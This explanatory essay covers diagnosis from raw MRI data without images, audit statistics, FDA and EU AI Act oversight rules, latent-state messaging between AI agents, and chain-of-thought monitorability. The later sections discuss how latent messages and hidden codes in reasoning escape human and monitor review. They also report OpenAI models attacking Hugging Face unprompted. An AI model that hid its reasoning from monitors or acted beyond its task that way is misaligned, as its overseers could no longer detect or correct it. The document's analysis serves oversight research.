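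If a classifier reads the image, an engineer can cover a suspicious area, run the classifier again and see whether the diagnosis changes. Covering the same area in k-MTR's decoded image would change nothing, because the diagnosis isn't made from that image. For the decoded image to affect the diagnosis, the engineer would have to feed it to the classifier, which would turn the system into an ordinary pipeline with a reconstruction step.

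Doctors also have to decide when to ask for the image. If they ask only after a positive result, they can catch false alarms but not missed disease. Decoding and storing an image for every patient makes it possible to catch both, and adds no scan time. A hospital with complete raw data can instead run a conventional reconstruction, which doesn't rely on a model's guesses.

### Completing the scan when the program is unsure

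With learned acquisition, the scanner has to collect any missing measurements from the patient, preferably while she is still in it. Du and colleagues' knee system can already stop early once it meets a user-set condition, such as a confidence score. A hospital could also have the scanner collect the remaining columns if confidence is still too low at the end of the measurement budget, so that a radiologist reads a full image.

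If the fast scan collects 8 percent of k-space and a share u of patients needs completion, the average collection is

8% + u × 92%.

With one patient in ten unsure, this comes to 17.2 percent. The scanner can reuse the columns it already has, as long as the patient hasn't moved.

This rule sends difficult cases to a person, which is probably the best use of a radiologist's time. It fails when the program is confident but wrong. It can also fail when the program is right, because a prostate cancer detector could confidently and correctly report a healthy prostate in a man who has a rectal tumour. Disagreement between several separately trained networks may be a better reason to refer a case than one network's low confidence, as the retina system's five maps suggest, but networks trained on the same scans can make the same mistake.

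### Completing it for a random sample

To catch confident mistakes, a hospital can complete some scans regardless of what the program reports. Suppose it does this for 5 percent of patients, chosen at random. The average collection is

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 8% = 12.6%.

Radiologists then read the full images and compare their findings with the program's results. If 300 audited patients produce no errors, the hospital can put an upper limit on the error rate p by solving

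(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a run of 300 correct results would have at most about a 5 percent chance of occurring. The hospital can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. At one audit per 20 patients, this takes 6,000 patients. If the audit finds three errors instead, the upper limit rises to about 2.6 percent.

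| Share of patients audited | Average k-space collected | Patients needed for 300 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9% | 30,000 |
| 5% | 12.6% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 17.2% | 3,000 |
| 20% | 26.4% | 1,500 |

A 1 percent limit on the error rate means little for a rare disease. If one person in 100 has the disease, a program that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 1 percent and about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 audits without an error. To show that the program misses fewer than about 10 percent of sick people, the audit would need to include around 30 sick people and find no misses. That would take about 3,000 audits, or 60,000 patients at the 5 percent audit rate. A hospital could show this sooner by auditing people with middling scores more often, as long as it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results to match.

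How the audit is run matters as much as its size. A computer should choose the patients, because a technician might spare those who are restless or in pain, whose scans may be the most likely to go wrong. The radiologists should read the images before they see the program's result, because people readily defer to it. Even then, the audit measures agreement with a radiologist, who can also be wrong.

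An audit is also slow to catch a new fault. If a software update makes the program wrong about one patient in ten, a 5 percent audit will find one such error per 200 patients on average. An audit also helps few individual patients. A 5 percent sample would be expected to include about one of the 17 men in the Swedish prostate screening study whose incidental findings clearly mattered.

The audit adds little time to a visit, because a scan involves more than collecting data. Staff also screen for metal, position the patient and the coil, and run short preparatory scans. At the rate Du and colleagues assume for the knee, a complete scan takes 160 seconds and 8 percent of it takes about 13 seconds. The audit raises the average to 20 seconds. If everything else takes ten minutes, an assumption made only for this example, the average visit lasts 620 seconds with the audit and 613 without it, compared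 with 760 if every patient gets a complete scan. The audit adds about 1 percent to the average visit. The fixed ten minutes also limit the time saved by scanning less, so cutting data collection by 92 percent shortens a visit by only about 19 percent.

The gradient-free scanner that González-Cebrián and colleagues simulated could never produce an image, however long the scan took. Auditing it would mean sending a random sample of patients to an ordinary scanner, which works only if they attend a second appointment.

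### What each design preserves

The table compares the designs by four uses of an image. An image protected by joint training or a frozen network would have the same uses as the ordinary image in the first row, as far as its quality allows, but the image-like maps after a fixed Fourier step would not. The table covers tissue maps and concept lists only in designs without an image, because a design that also kept the image would have every use in the first row and would show what the diagnosis depends on.

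| Design | Checking a diagnosis | Noticing a faulty scan | Unexpected findings | Comparison with later scans | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image from a complete scan | Yes, but not its basis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full scan time |
| Tissue map alone | Whether it fits the map | Partly, if maps disagree or show artefacts | Only labelled tissues | Labelled tissues only | Outlining by hand; no accuracy lost in the retina test |
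| Concept list alone | Whether it fits the list, apart from leakage | No | No | Listed findings only | Concept labels; from no accuracy lost (knees) to 6.6 points (skin lesions) |
| Image decoded on demand | Yes, but not its basis | Partly | Partly, since the decoder fills gaps | Yes, if stored | Training a decoder; no extra scan time |
| Full scan when the program is unsure | For those patients | Only if the fault lowers confidence | For those patients | For those patients | The other 92% of k-space for each of them |
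| Full scan for a random 5% | For 1 patient in 20, plus an overall error rate | For 1 in 20 | For 1 in 20 | For 1 in 20 | Average collection rises from 8% to 12.6% |

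## Do medical device rules require a step that people can review?

Completing the scan for a random 5 percent of patients would add little time, but a manufacturer might skip this step if no law required it. American and European rules require evidence that a diagnostic device works. With few exceptions, they don't clearly require an image, although some European duties are hard to meet without one.

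### The American exemption for advice that doctors can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose a disease normally counts as a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

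- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system".
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

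The fourth condition helps decide whether software falls outside device regulation. It doesn't make a checkpoint mandatory, because a manufacturer whose software fails the condition can still seek the FDA's authorisation and sell the product as a device.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document from January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It recommends supporting independent review with a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also show relevant patient information and flag missing or corrupted inputs. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for a review and automation bias is stronger under time pressure.

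In one of the guidance's examples, a program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and give doctors a summary of its performance. The FDA still treats the program as a device, and good average results wouldn't exempt it, because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its training data or the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

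FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision is not a fundamental deregulation, because it keeps many of the earlier policies.

### Raw data don't avoid regulation

A classifier that reads k-space fails the first condition. The FDA counts anything that measures a parameter of the body for a medical purpose as a signal acquisition system, and its examples include radiological imaging systems. The imaging example also mentions software that generates an image, a step that direct inference skips. But the guidance also classifies two programs that don't need an image as devices. One diagnoses meningitis from spectroscopy of spinal fluid, and the other diagnoses bronchitis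 from the sound of a cough.

A readable step can still determine how much of a pipeline the FDA regulates. The guidance treats both a radiologist's report and a summary of a legally marketed detection program's output as medical information. Software that drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings can avoid device requirements if a professional reviews and finalises the draft. If the same software analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it as a device.

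Suppose a company sells one program that detects lesions in a scan and another that suggests follow-up options based on the written findings. The first is a device, but the second may be exempt. If the company merges them and trains them end to end, with only a latent representation passing between them, the whole product analyses a scan, so it is a device. The exemption therefore gives the company a modest reason to keep the written findings.

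### Results that no clinician has checked

The FDA has authorised devices that give a result without a clinician reading the images. It authorised the first, IDx-DR, in April 2018. IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

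The manufacturer tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87 percent of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo pathway, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and set special controls for similar devices that came later. Manufacturers have to measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that are correct) under the expected conditions of use. The controls don't require a clinician to be able to follow how the software reached its result.

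However, the rules assume that there is a photograph. Manufacturers have to train operators to take good images, and the label has to warn about anything that affects image quality. An eye specialist can also open the photographs later and disagree with the software. IDx-DR is therefore a precedent for leaving a result unchecked only when a clinician would be able to check it.

Later autonomous devices also analyse images that people can view. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and both analyse photographs of the retina. In Europe, ChestLink received approval in 2022 to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

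DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, is closer to direct inference because it doesn't take a picture. It shines light on a skin lesion, measures how the light scatters and recommends further investigation or monitoring. In its main study, it flagged about 96 percent of skin cancers but cleared only about 21 percent of benign lesions. The FDA authorised it as an aid for doctors who already find a lesion suspicious. Unlike a doctor who receives a score for a patient's prostate, these doctors can look directly at the tissue being assessed.

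### What a raw-data diagnostic would have to show

A manufacturer can use 510(k), the quickest common route, if its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It would have trouble finding a match for a k-space classifier that works without a radiologist. American regulations define an MRI scanner as a device that presents images, spectra or both. The class for software that marks suspicious areas, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers programs that work on "previously acquired medical images" and are not meant to replace a radiologist's review. The De Novo pathway seems more likely for a moderate-risk use. A high-risk use would probably need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

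The guidance doesn't cover diagnosis from k-space, so the evidence the FDA would want is open to interpretation. By analogy with IDx-DR, the manufacturer would have to compare the device's results with an independent diagnosis, using the kinds of clinics and patients the device is meant for. It would also have to show that the results are consistent across scanner models and repeated scans. Because an operator couldn't see that a scan had failed, the software would need its own test for unusable signals.

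A trial as large as the one for IDx-DR could meet the first of these demands and still include too few people with metal implants to show whether the device works for them.

### The European AI Act and its moving dates

In the European Union, medical device manufacturers have to follow *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Most diagnostic software needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Under the AI Act of 2024, an AI system generally counts as high-risk if it is a device that needs this assessment, or a safety component of one.

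The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, lists medical devices among these products.

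Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include the input data that led to a match. Article 12 has no such rule for medical devices, so a scanner's log could probably record the time, software version, signal quality and score without storing any k-space data. Manufacturers and hospitals must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

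Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits. They must also describe its ability to provide information that explains an output, but only "where applicable", so a system that can't explain individual results may still comply.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

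- understand its abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

### Will these articles ever apply to scanners?

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Medical Device Regulation is in Section A, so the Act applies directly to medical devices. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products under the laws in Section B. Under the European Union's July regulation, those laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

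During the negotiations on that regulation, the European Parliament wanted to move medical devices to Section B. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". The industry association MedTech Europe, which wanted a single set of rules, reported that the governments' position had prevailed and both laws would apply in parallel. Under the compromise, the European Commission can still limit particular AI Act duties where device law protects people equally well.

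The dispute has now moved to the reform of device law, which the European Commission put forward in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal would make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The reform isn't law yet, but if it passes before August 2028, Articles 12 to 14 might never apply directly to a diagnostic scanner.

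### Does anyone have to make or keep an image?

One clause of the European Union's device regulation comes close to requiring an image. It requires diagnostic devices that use ionising radiation, such as CT scanners, to achieve an image quality, an output quality, or both, that suits their medical purpose. This wording seems to allow a CT scanner that outputs only a diagnosis. The clause doesn't cover MRI, which doesn't use ionising radiation.

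The US definition of an MRI scanner describes what the device presents, but doesn't forbid other kinds of device. Similarly, the federal regulation *Medical image storage device* (eCFR) defines a type of storage hardware, but doesn't specify what hospitals must store on it.

Mammography is an exception because American rules require clinics to keep a patient's mammograms for at least five years, or ten if she has no later ones at that clinic, and require a physician to interpret each examination. Under these rules, a direct-inference system could not replace a mammogram. State and national laws on medical records can also require hospitals and clinics to keep images. A duty to keep images doesn't necessarily cover the raw data behind them, so a hospital could comply and still be unable to run a new reconstruction.

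### Where statistics are enough

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act discusses a diagnostic scanner that produces no image, so the table is the author's interpretation of the rules.

| Duty | Could a system without an image meet it? |
|---|---|
| Show accuracy in the intended patients (US and EU device law) | Yes, with a clinical trial |
| Record events (AI Act, Article 12) | Yes, with a log of scans, signal quality and scores |
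| State accuracy and limits (Article 13) | Yes, from the same trial |
| Let users interpret the output (Articles 13 and 14) | Probably, if a score of 0.8 means that about 80 percent of such patients are ill |
| Let people detect anomalies (Article 14) | Partly, through automatic checks and audits |
| Let people override a result (Article 14) | Formally yes, but with little to base the decision on |
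| Let a professional review the basis of a recommendation (US exemption) | Not needed, because software that analyses signals can't use the exemption anyway |
| Keep mammograms (US mammography rules) | No |

Both difficult rows come from Article 14. A manufacturer could argue that a doctor oversees the system effectively if she knows its error rates, receives a warning when the signal is poor and can order an ordinary scan whenever she disagrees. The words "appropriate and proportionate" support this reading, as does the fact that doctors already act on laboratory results they can't verify by eye.

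A patient group could answer that a doctor who sees only a score cannot recognise an unexpected error in an individual case. She could override the score because of the patient's symptoms, but screening patients usually have no symptoms. On this reading, Article 14 would require giving the doctor something to compare the score with, such as an image on demand.

The manufacturer's reading seems more likely to prevail, because Article 14 doesn't mention intermediate steps and the AI Act covers many systems that have no readable ones. A harmonised standard could settle the matter, since the law presumes that a system built to such a standard complies. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk AI, and it covers quality management rather than human oversight.

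## What is lost when AI agents exchange internal states instead of text?

A team of AI agents usually leaves a readable record without extra work because language models communicate in text, whereas a scanner has to compute an image before people have anything to look at. Since about 2023, researchers have also built teams whose agents exchange internal numbers instead of text, which can be faster but leaves no messages to read.

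### The record of an ordinary team

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice, and its owner gives the problem to three agents. The planner writes a list of steps: find the affected orders, find the cause, don't issue refunds yet. The worker searches the order database, edits the shop's code and runs tests. Each of these actions is a tool call, a command that a language model writes for another program to carry out. The checker reads the plan, the new code and the test results, and approves the work or asks for changes. Afterwards, the log contains the messages, the plan, the code, and every tool call with its result. Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens* that such a record is useful both for auditing and for finding faults.

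*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a real record of text messages between agents. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver had to work out how many bees return to a hive at the end of a day. Thirty bees leave, 15 come back, another 60 leave, and then every bee still outside returns. The correct answer is 75, but the team answered 15. A reader can find the mistake in the messages. The critic wrote that only the first group of bees mattered, the refiner based the plan on that reading, and the solver gave the resulting number.

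### How LatentMAS works

LatentMAS, a system Zou and colleagues first released in November 2025, removes these messages. An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An input table turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network's layers turn the embedding into another list, the last hidden state, and an output table converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

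LatentMAS changes the process as follows:

1. The planner receives the question and its instructions as ordinary text and computes its last hidden state.
2. Instead of picking a token, the software multiplies the hidden state by an alignment matrix and feeds the result back to the planner as its next input.
3. The planner repeats this step, typically 40 to 80 times, without writing a word.
4. The software copies the planner's working memory into the critic. This memory, called the key-value cache, holds the numbers that every layer has stored about the prompt and the latent steps. The critic continues as if it had processed all of this itself.
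5. The critic and the refiner work in the same way, and only the solver writes text.

The alignment matrix is needed because hidden states and embeddings represent the same token with different numbers. If h is the hidden state and e the next input, then

e = hW, where W ≈ W_out⁺ W_in.

W_in and W_out are the input and output tables, and the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which is the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square. Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only the tokens "yes" and "no". Their output entries are (2, 0) and (0, 4), and their input entries are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The matrix turns the hidden state (2, 0) into (0, 1), the input for "yes". It turns (1, 2), the midpoint of the two output entries, into (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the two input entries. A model writing text would have to choose one of the words. LatentMAS can pass on the mixture, but no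 word in the vocabulary corresponds to it.

LatentMAS involves no training, because the software calculates the matrix once from tables the model already has. The readable step is gone because engineers removed it, not because training changed its meaning.

### Faster, and about as accurate

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks covering school and competition mathematics, science and medical exam questions, and programming. They used five open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows three of the results for the chain of four agents.

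| Task and model | Accuracy, one model alone | Accuracy, text team | Accuracy, LatentMAS | Output tokens, text / LatentMAS | Seconds, text / LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 82.4% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 3,172 / 607 | 1,970 / 375 |
| Medical exam, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 4,260 / 1,555 | 1,923 / 928 |
| Programming, Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 81.1% | 86.5% | 5,934 / 2,042 | 4,062 / 1,285 |

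On average, LatentMAS was 4 times as fast as the text-based chain and produced 70.8 percent fewer output tokens. In a second arrangement, where a summariser combines the work of three specialists, it was 4.3 times as fast and produced 83.7 percent fewer.

The gains in accuracy are much smaller. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 14.6 percent, but that is relative to a single model. Compared with teams that exchange text, the paper reports average gains of 2.8 percent for the chain and 4.6 percent for the specialists. Its own tables suggest even smaller gains, averaging about 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists across the 24 combinations of task and Qwen3 model. The competition mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The case for LatentMAS therefore rests mainly on speed and cost.

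### LatCom compresses the messages

Each additional agent or latent step gives the receiving agent more numbers to process. *LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) limits this growth by training a compressor network while keeping the agents themselves frozen. Three specialists take 40 latent steps each, producing 120 lists of numbers, and the compressor turns these into 64 lists for the receiving agent.

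LatCom averaged 76.3 percent accuracy across seven benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, compared with 75.9 percent for LatentMAS and 75.6 percent for a team of agents that exchanged text. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 80.2, 79.6 and 79.2 percent, respectively. With Qwen3-4B, LatCom ran 2.46 times as fast as LatentMAS on average and cut output tokens by 70.3 percent.

The researchers call the 64 lists "receiver-readable", meaning that the receiving model can use them, not that a person can read them. Training rewards the compressor when the frozen receiver gives the right answer. As in the liver experiment, freezing a network keeps the intermediate step usable by that network, but here nothing requires the step to take a form that people understand.

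The compressor could also learn to produce numbers that lead the receiver to good answers regardless of what the senders had worked out. To prevent this, the researchers added a training term that keeps the receiver's behaviour close to its behaviour with the uncompressed message. Without it, accuracy on school mathematics after the first stage of training was 68.4 percent instead of 80.1 percent.

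Compression can also mix material from all three specialists in each of the 64 lists, so someone who managed to interpret a list still might not know which agent contributed what.

### Does any product work this way?

Research on such methods is broad. *The Latent Space*, an April survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), cites at least 300 works and groups the research by seven abilities, including reasoning, planning, memory and collaboration between agents. It lists human readability as a property of text that latent representations lack. Liu compares 18 agent communication methods that were available by mid-July 2026. In October, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) extended the exchange of internal states to models that fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing it from left to right, using messages of 512 numbers each.

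It is unclear whether any deployed product uses latent messages. LatentMAS and LatCom are research systems, tested on open models that are small by current standards. Both methods need access to the internal states of both models, which a business that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. The company that runs the model has this access and could switch its agents to latent messages with customers noticing only faster answers.

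Passing a cache between models doesn't always remove the readable record. Some systems, which Liu treats separately, reuse the cache of an existing text only to avoid processing it twice, and the text is still there to read.

### What remains in the log

If the shop's three agents used LatentMAS, the log would be missing the plan and the checker's objections. It would still contain the owner's request, each agent's fixed instructions, the tool calls with their results, and the final report. Tool calls have to stay readable because a database can't run a hidden state.

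Suppose the worker issues refunds and some customers get too much money. If the agents exchange text, the owner can read the planner's message not to issue refunds yet and see that the worker departed from the plan. With latent messages, she can see the refund command but not whether it came from the planner. She could correct the refunds, but she wouldn't know which agent's instructions to change.

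The final text can refer to messages that nobody can read. When LatentMAS correctly answered the bee question, its solver justified the calculation with the words "According to the refiner's plan", but the refiner had not written one. A reader can check that 15 and 60 make 75, but cannot tell whether the refiner or the solver worked this out.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports that repeating a run with an identical configuration reproduced the output exactly. An engineer could therefore replay a failure from stored caches and experiment with it, but could not read what the agents exchanged.

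### Swapping the messages

An engineer can test whether a message's content matters, without translating it into text, by giving the receiving agent a message that the sender produced for a different question. If the answers are just as good, the content didn't matter.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested LatentMAS by replacing the message for one question with the message from another. Qwen3-8B answered 93.7 percent of school mathematics questions correctly with either message. On medical exam questions, it scored 75.2 percent with the right message and 74.8 percent with one from another question. Replacing the medical messages with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, so the receiver benefited from getting a well-formed message, but which question the message came from made little difference.

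The result was different when only the sender had the necessary information. The researchers gave the sender four invented names, each with a code word, and asked the receiver which name belonged to a certain code word. With the right message, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a message from another question, it answered 53 to 60 correctly, fewer than it would have by guessing. In most cases, it chose the answer that fitted the other question.

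In the benchmarks, every agent sees the whole question and could answer it alone, so the agents have little to communicate. In the shop, the planner may be the only agent that has read the owner's request to hold back refunds. Latent messages clearly carry information when one agent has seen something the others haven't, and that is also when a missing record matters most.

Zhang and Emu's results on ordinary benchmarks were more mixed. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 6.7 points higher when it received the message for the same problem than when it received messages from other problems. For Qwen3-8B on 40 problems, the difference was 1.9 points and could have been due to chance.

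Systems with similar accuracy can also differ in how their agents influence each other. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) let one agent reconsider its answer after receiving a message from another. They looked separately at pairs in which exactly one agent had started with the right answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions, with latent messages adapted from LatentMAS.

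| Message | Wrong agent corrected by a right one | Right agent misled by a wrong one | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 80% | 58% | 70.9% |
| Latent | 70% | 67% | 69.9% |

Text and latent messages both often led an agent to change a correct answer to a wrong one. When the message is text, a person can read the argument that changed the answer and perhaps write better instructions for the next run. If the agents exchange latent messages instead, the log contains only the answers before and after the exchange.

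### Turning the messages back into text

Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" for finding errors. Each agent carries out its latent steps and separately writes a text in response to the same prompt and incoming message. Only the latent steps go to the next agent, so the text is a second output of the agent, not a translation of the message it sends.

The researchers checked by hand 100 such texts produced with Qwen3-14B on school mathematics problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the agents' final answer was correct, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong. They conclude that debug mode is a reliable probe.

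That conclusion goes too far, because the figures measure how often the text and the answer are right or wrong together, not whether the text has the same content as the message. Both would tend to be right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones, even if the text had nothing to do with the message. A better test would be to alter the message and check whether the text changes to match.

One of the printed examples gives mixed evidence on whether the texts reflect what the agents passed on. The problem asks for the total price of some toys, including a doll that costs as much as three action figures. The critic's and refiner's texts wrongly add the price of a toy car to the doll, and the final answer contains the same mistake, 54 dollars instead of 50, so these texts do seem to reflect what was passed on. But the planner's text includes a step for the doll's price, while the critic's text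 restates the plan without the doll and then criticises it for that omission. Either the critic failed to pick up the step from the message, or the planner's latent steps never contained it, and it is impossible to tell which from the texts.

Debug mode also makes every agent write again, so leaving it on all the time would give up much of the saving.

A real translation of the agents' messages would have to be derived from the numbers they exchange. Some researchers train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's hidden states. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle receives the hidden states from one layer at the last ten tokens of a prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares an oracle with another kind of model that puts hidden states into words. The two models' descriptions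 of the same hidden state shared only a minority of their concepts, so at least one description must have been incomplete or wrong. Both papers examine the internal states of single models, and neither measures how accurately these methods would describe messages between agents.

Other designs still produce some text. In *StateBridge* (2026), the sender writes a full message, but the software passes on only the hidden states of the last tokens (64, for example). An engineer could save the written message, but the hidden states may carry information that the words don't. *HyLaT* (2026) sends text and latent tokens together. In its second round of discussion, an agent's latent tokens drew mainly on the other agent's latent tokens, which suggests that someone reading only the text would miss part of the exchange.

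### How this differs from losing an image

Supporters of latent messages and supporters of diagnosis from raw data both argue that the readable step throws information away. Liu estimates that a single token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has room for more than 40,000. But a text message can contain many tokens, and the swapped messages show that the extra room in a hidden state doesn't necessarily hold useful information. Zou and colleagues call their transfer "lossless". They prove that copying the cache gives the same result as having the next agent process the sender's inputs and latent steps again, but not that the next agent needs anything a good written message would leave out.

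A hospital that has kept complete k-space data can compute an image from it with the inverse Fourier transform, but no comparable formula turns a stored cache into the message the planner would have written.

Unlike a medical image, which can be compared with measurements of the patient's body, a message between agents is not a measurement. If the planner writes that the payment code runs twice, the shop's owner can check that claim against the code. But she can't check in the same way whether this was the planner's real reason for its plan. The same problem affects the reasoning a single model writes down.

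When a planner agent communicates with a worker agent only in text, the log contains everything the planner told the worker, unless the wording carries a hidden code. The log may still leave out the planner's reasons. If the agents exchange internal states instead, a translation of a message into text could be correct in every sentence and still omit the part the worker acted on.

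## Does a language model's written reasoning stay readable, and what does that cost?

The shop's planner may write out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it sends the worker a plan. If the reasoning shows the planner considering refunds despite the owner's request to wait, the owner could step in before any money leaves the account. A second language model, called a monitor, could also read the reasoning and warn her.

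Companies already use chains of thought in this way. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. According to the policy director Peter Wildeford, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*). OpenAI has said that its monitor would probably have caught the attack if the monitor had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

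### A checkpoint that nobody planned

Developers train models to write a chain of thought because it improves the answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argues that it is largely luck that people can read it. He recalls that ten years ago researchers expected AI agents to reason in lists of numbers, in which case people could have monitored only the agents' behaviour.

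The luck comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each token, information passes through the layers once, from first to last. A step of a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. To continue the calculation, the model writes a token, which enters at the first layer in the next round. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), describes this text as the only way information can get from later layers back to earlier ones.

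Suppose a model has four layers, and each can add one number to a running total. To add 12 numbers, the model has to write down a subtotal after the fourth number and another after the eighth. A reader can check both subtotals but can't see the four additions that produced each one. A model with 12 layers could add all the numbers without writing any subtotals.

Korbak concludes that transformers must use readable text as working memory when a task is hard enough. On easier tasks, the model may not need the text, so the text can have little to do with the answer. Even on hard tasks, the argument shows only that information has to pass through the text. As with the scrambled images, the model could write in any code it can decode later and reach the same answers. Models probably write readable English because they first learned from human writing, and later training may have done little to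 push them away from it.

### Readable, complete and faithful

A chain of thought can be readable without being complete, that is, without containing the steps needed to reach the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers asked Astra a trivia question about a historical official and told it to think about anything else. Astra answered correctly, but its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and dust floating in the air, and contained none of the reasoning behind the answer.

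A text can also be readable and complete without being faithful, which means that it matches the calculation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three kinds of failure and a test for each:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. Researchers can add a hint to the question and, if it changes the answer, check whether the text mentions it.
- The model needs the extra calculation that writing allows, but the words don't reflect that calculation. Researchers can change or delete parts of the text and see whether the answers get worse as expected.
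- The wording carries a hidden code. Researchers can rephrase the text without changing its meaning, much as an engineer can add invisible noise to an image. If the answers get worse, the exact wording mattered.

None of these tests detects all three failures.

### Scoring the text

Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal calculations. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore measure the other two properties, which they call legibility and coverage, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on each property. To score 4 for legibility, the text must be easy to follow and in the user's language. To score 4 for coverage, it must let a user with the same expertise reach the answer without working out any further difficult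 steps.

They score only correct answers to hard questions, because the model might not need written reasoning for an easy question, and a low score on a wrong answer might reflect the model's confusion rather than reasoning missing from the text.

To check the method, the researchers damaged good chains of thought. When they encoded the text or replaced words with nonsense, the legibility score fell to between 0 and 50 percent of the maximum. Removing paragraphs lowered the coverage score but often left legibility high, so the method can distinguish unreadable text from missing steps. The researchers then scored five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. The table shows the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

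| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

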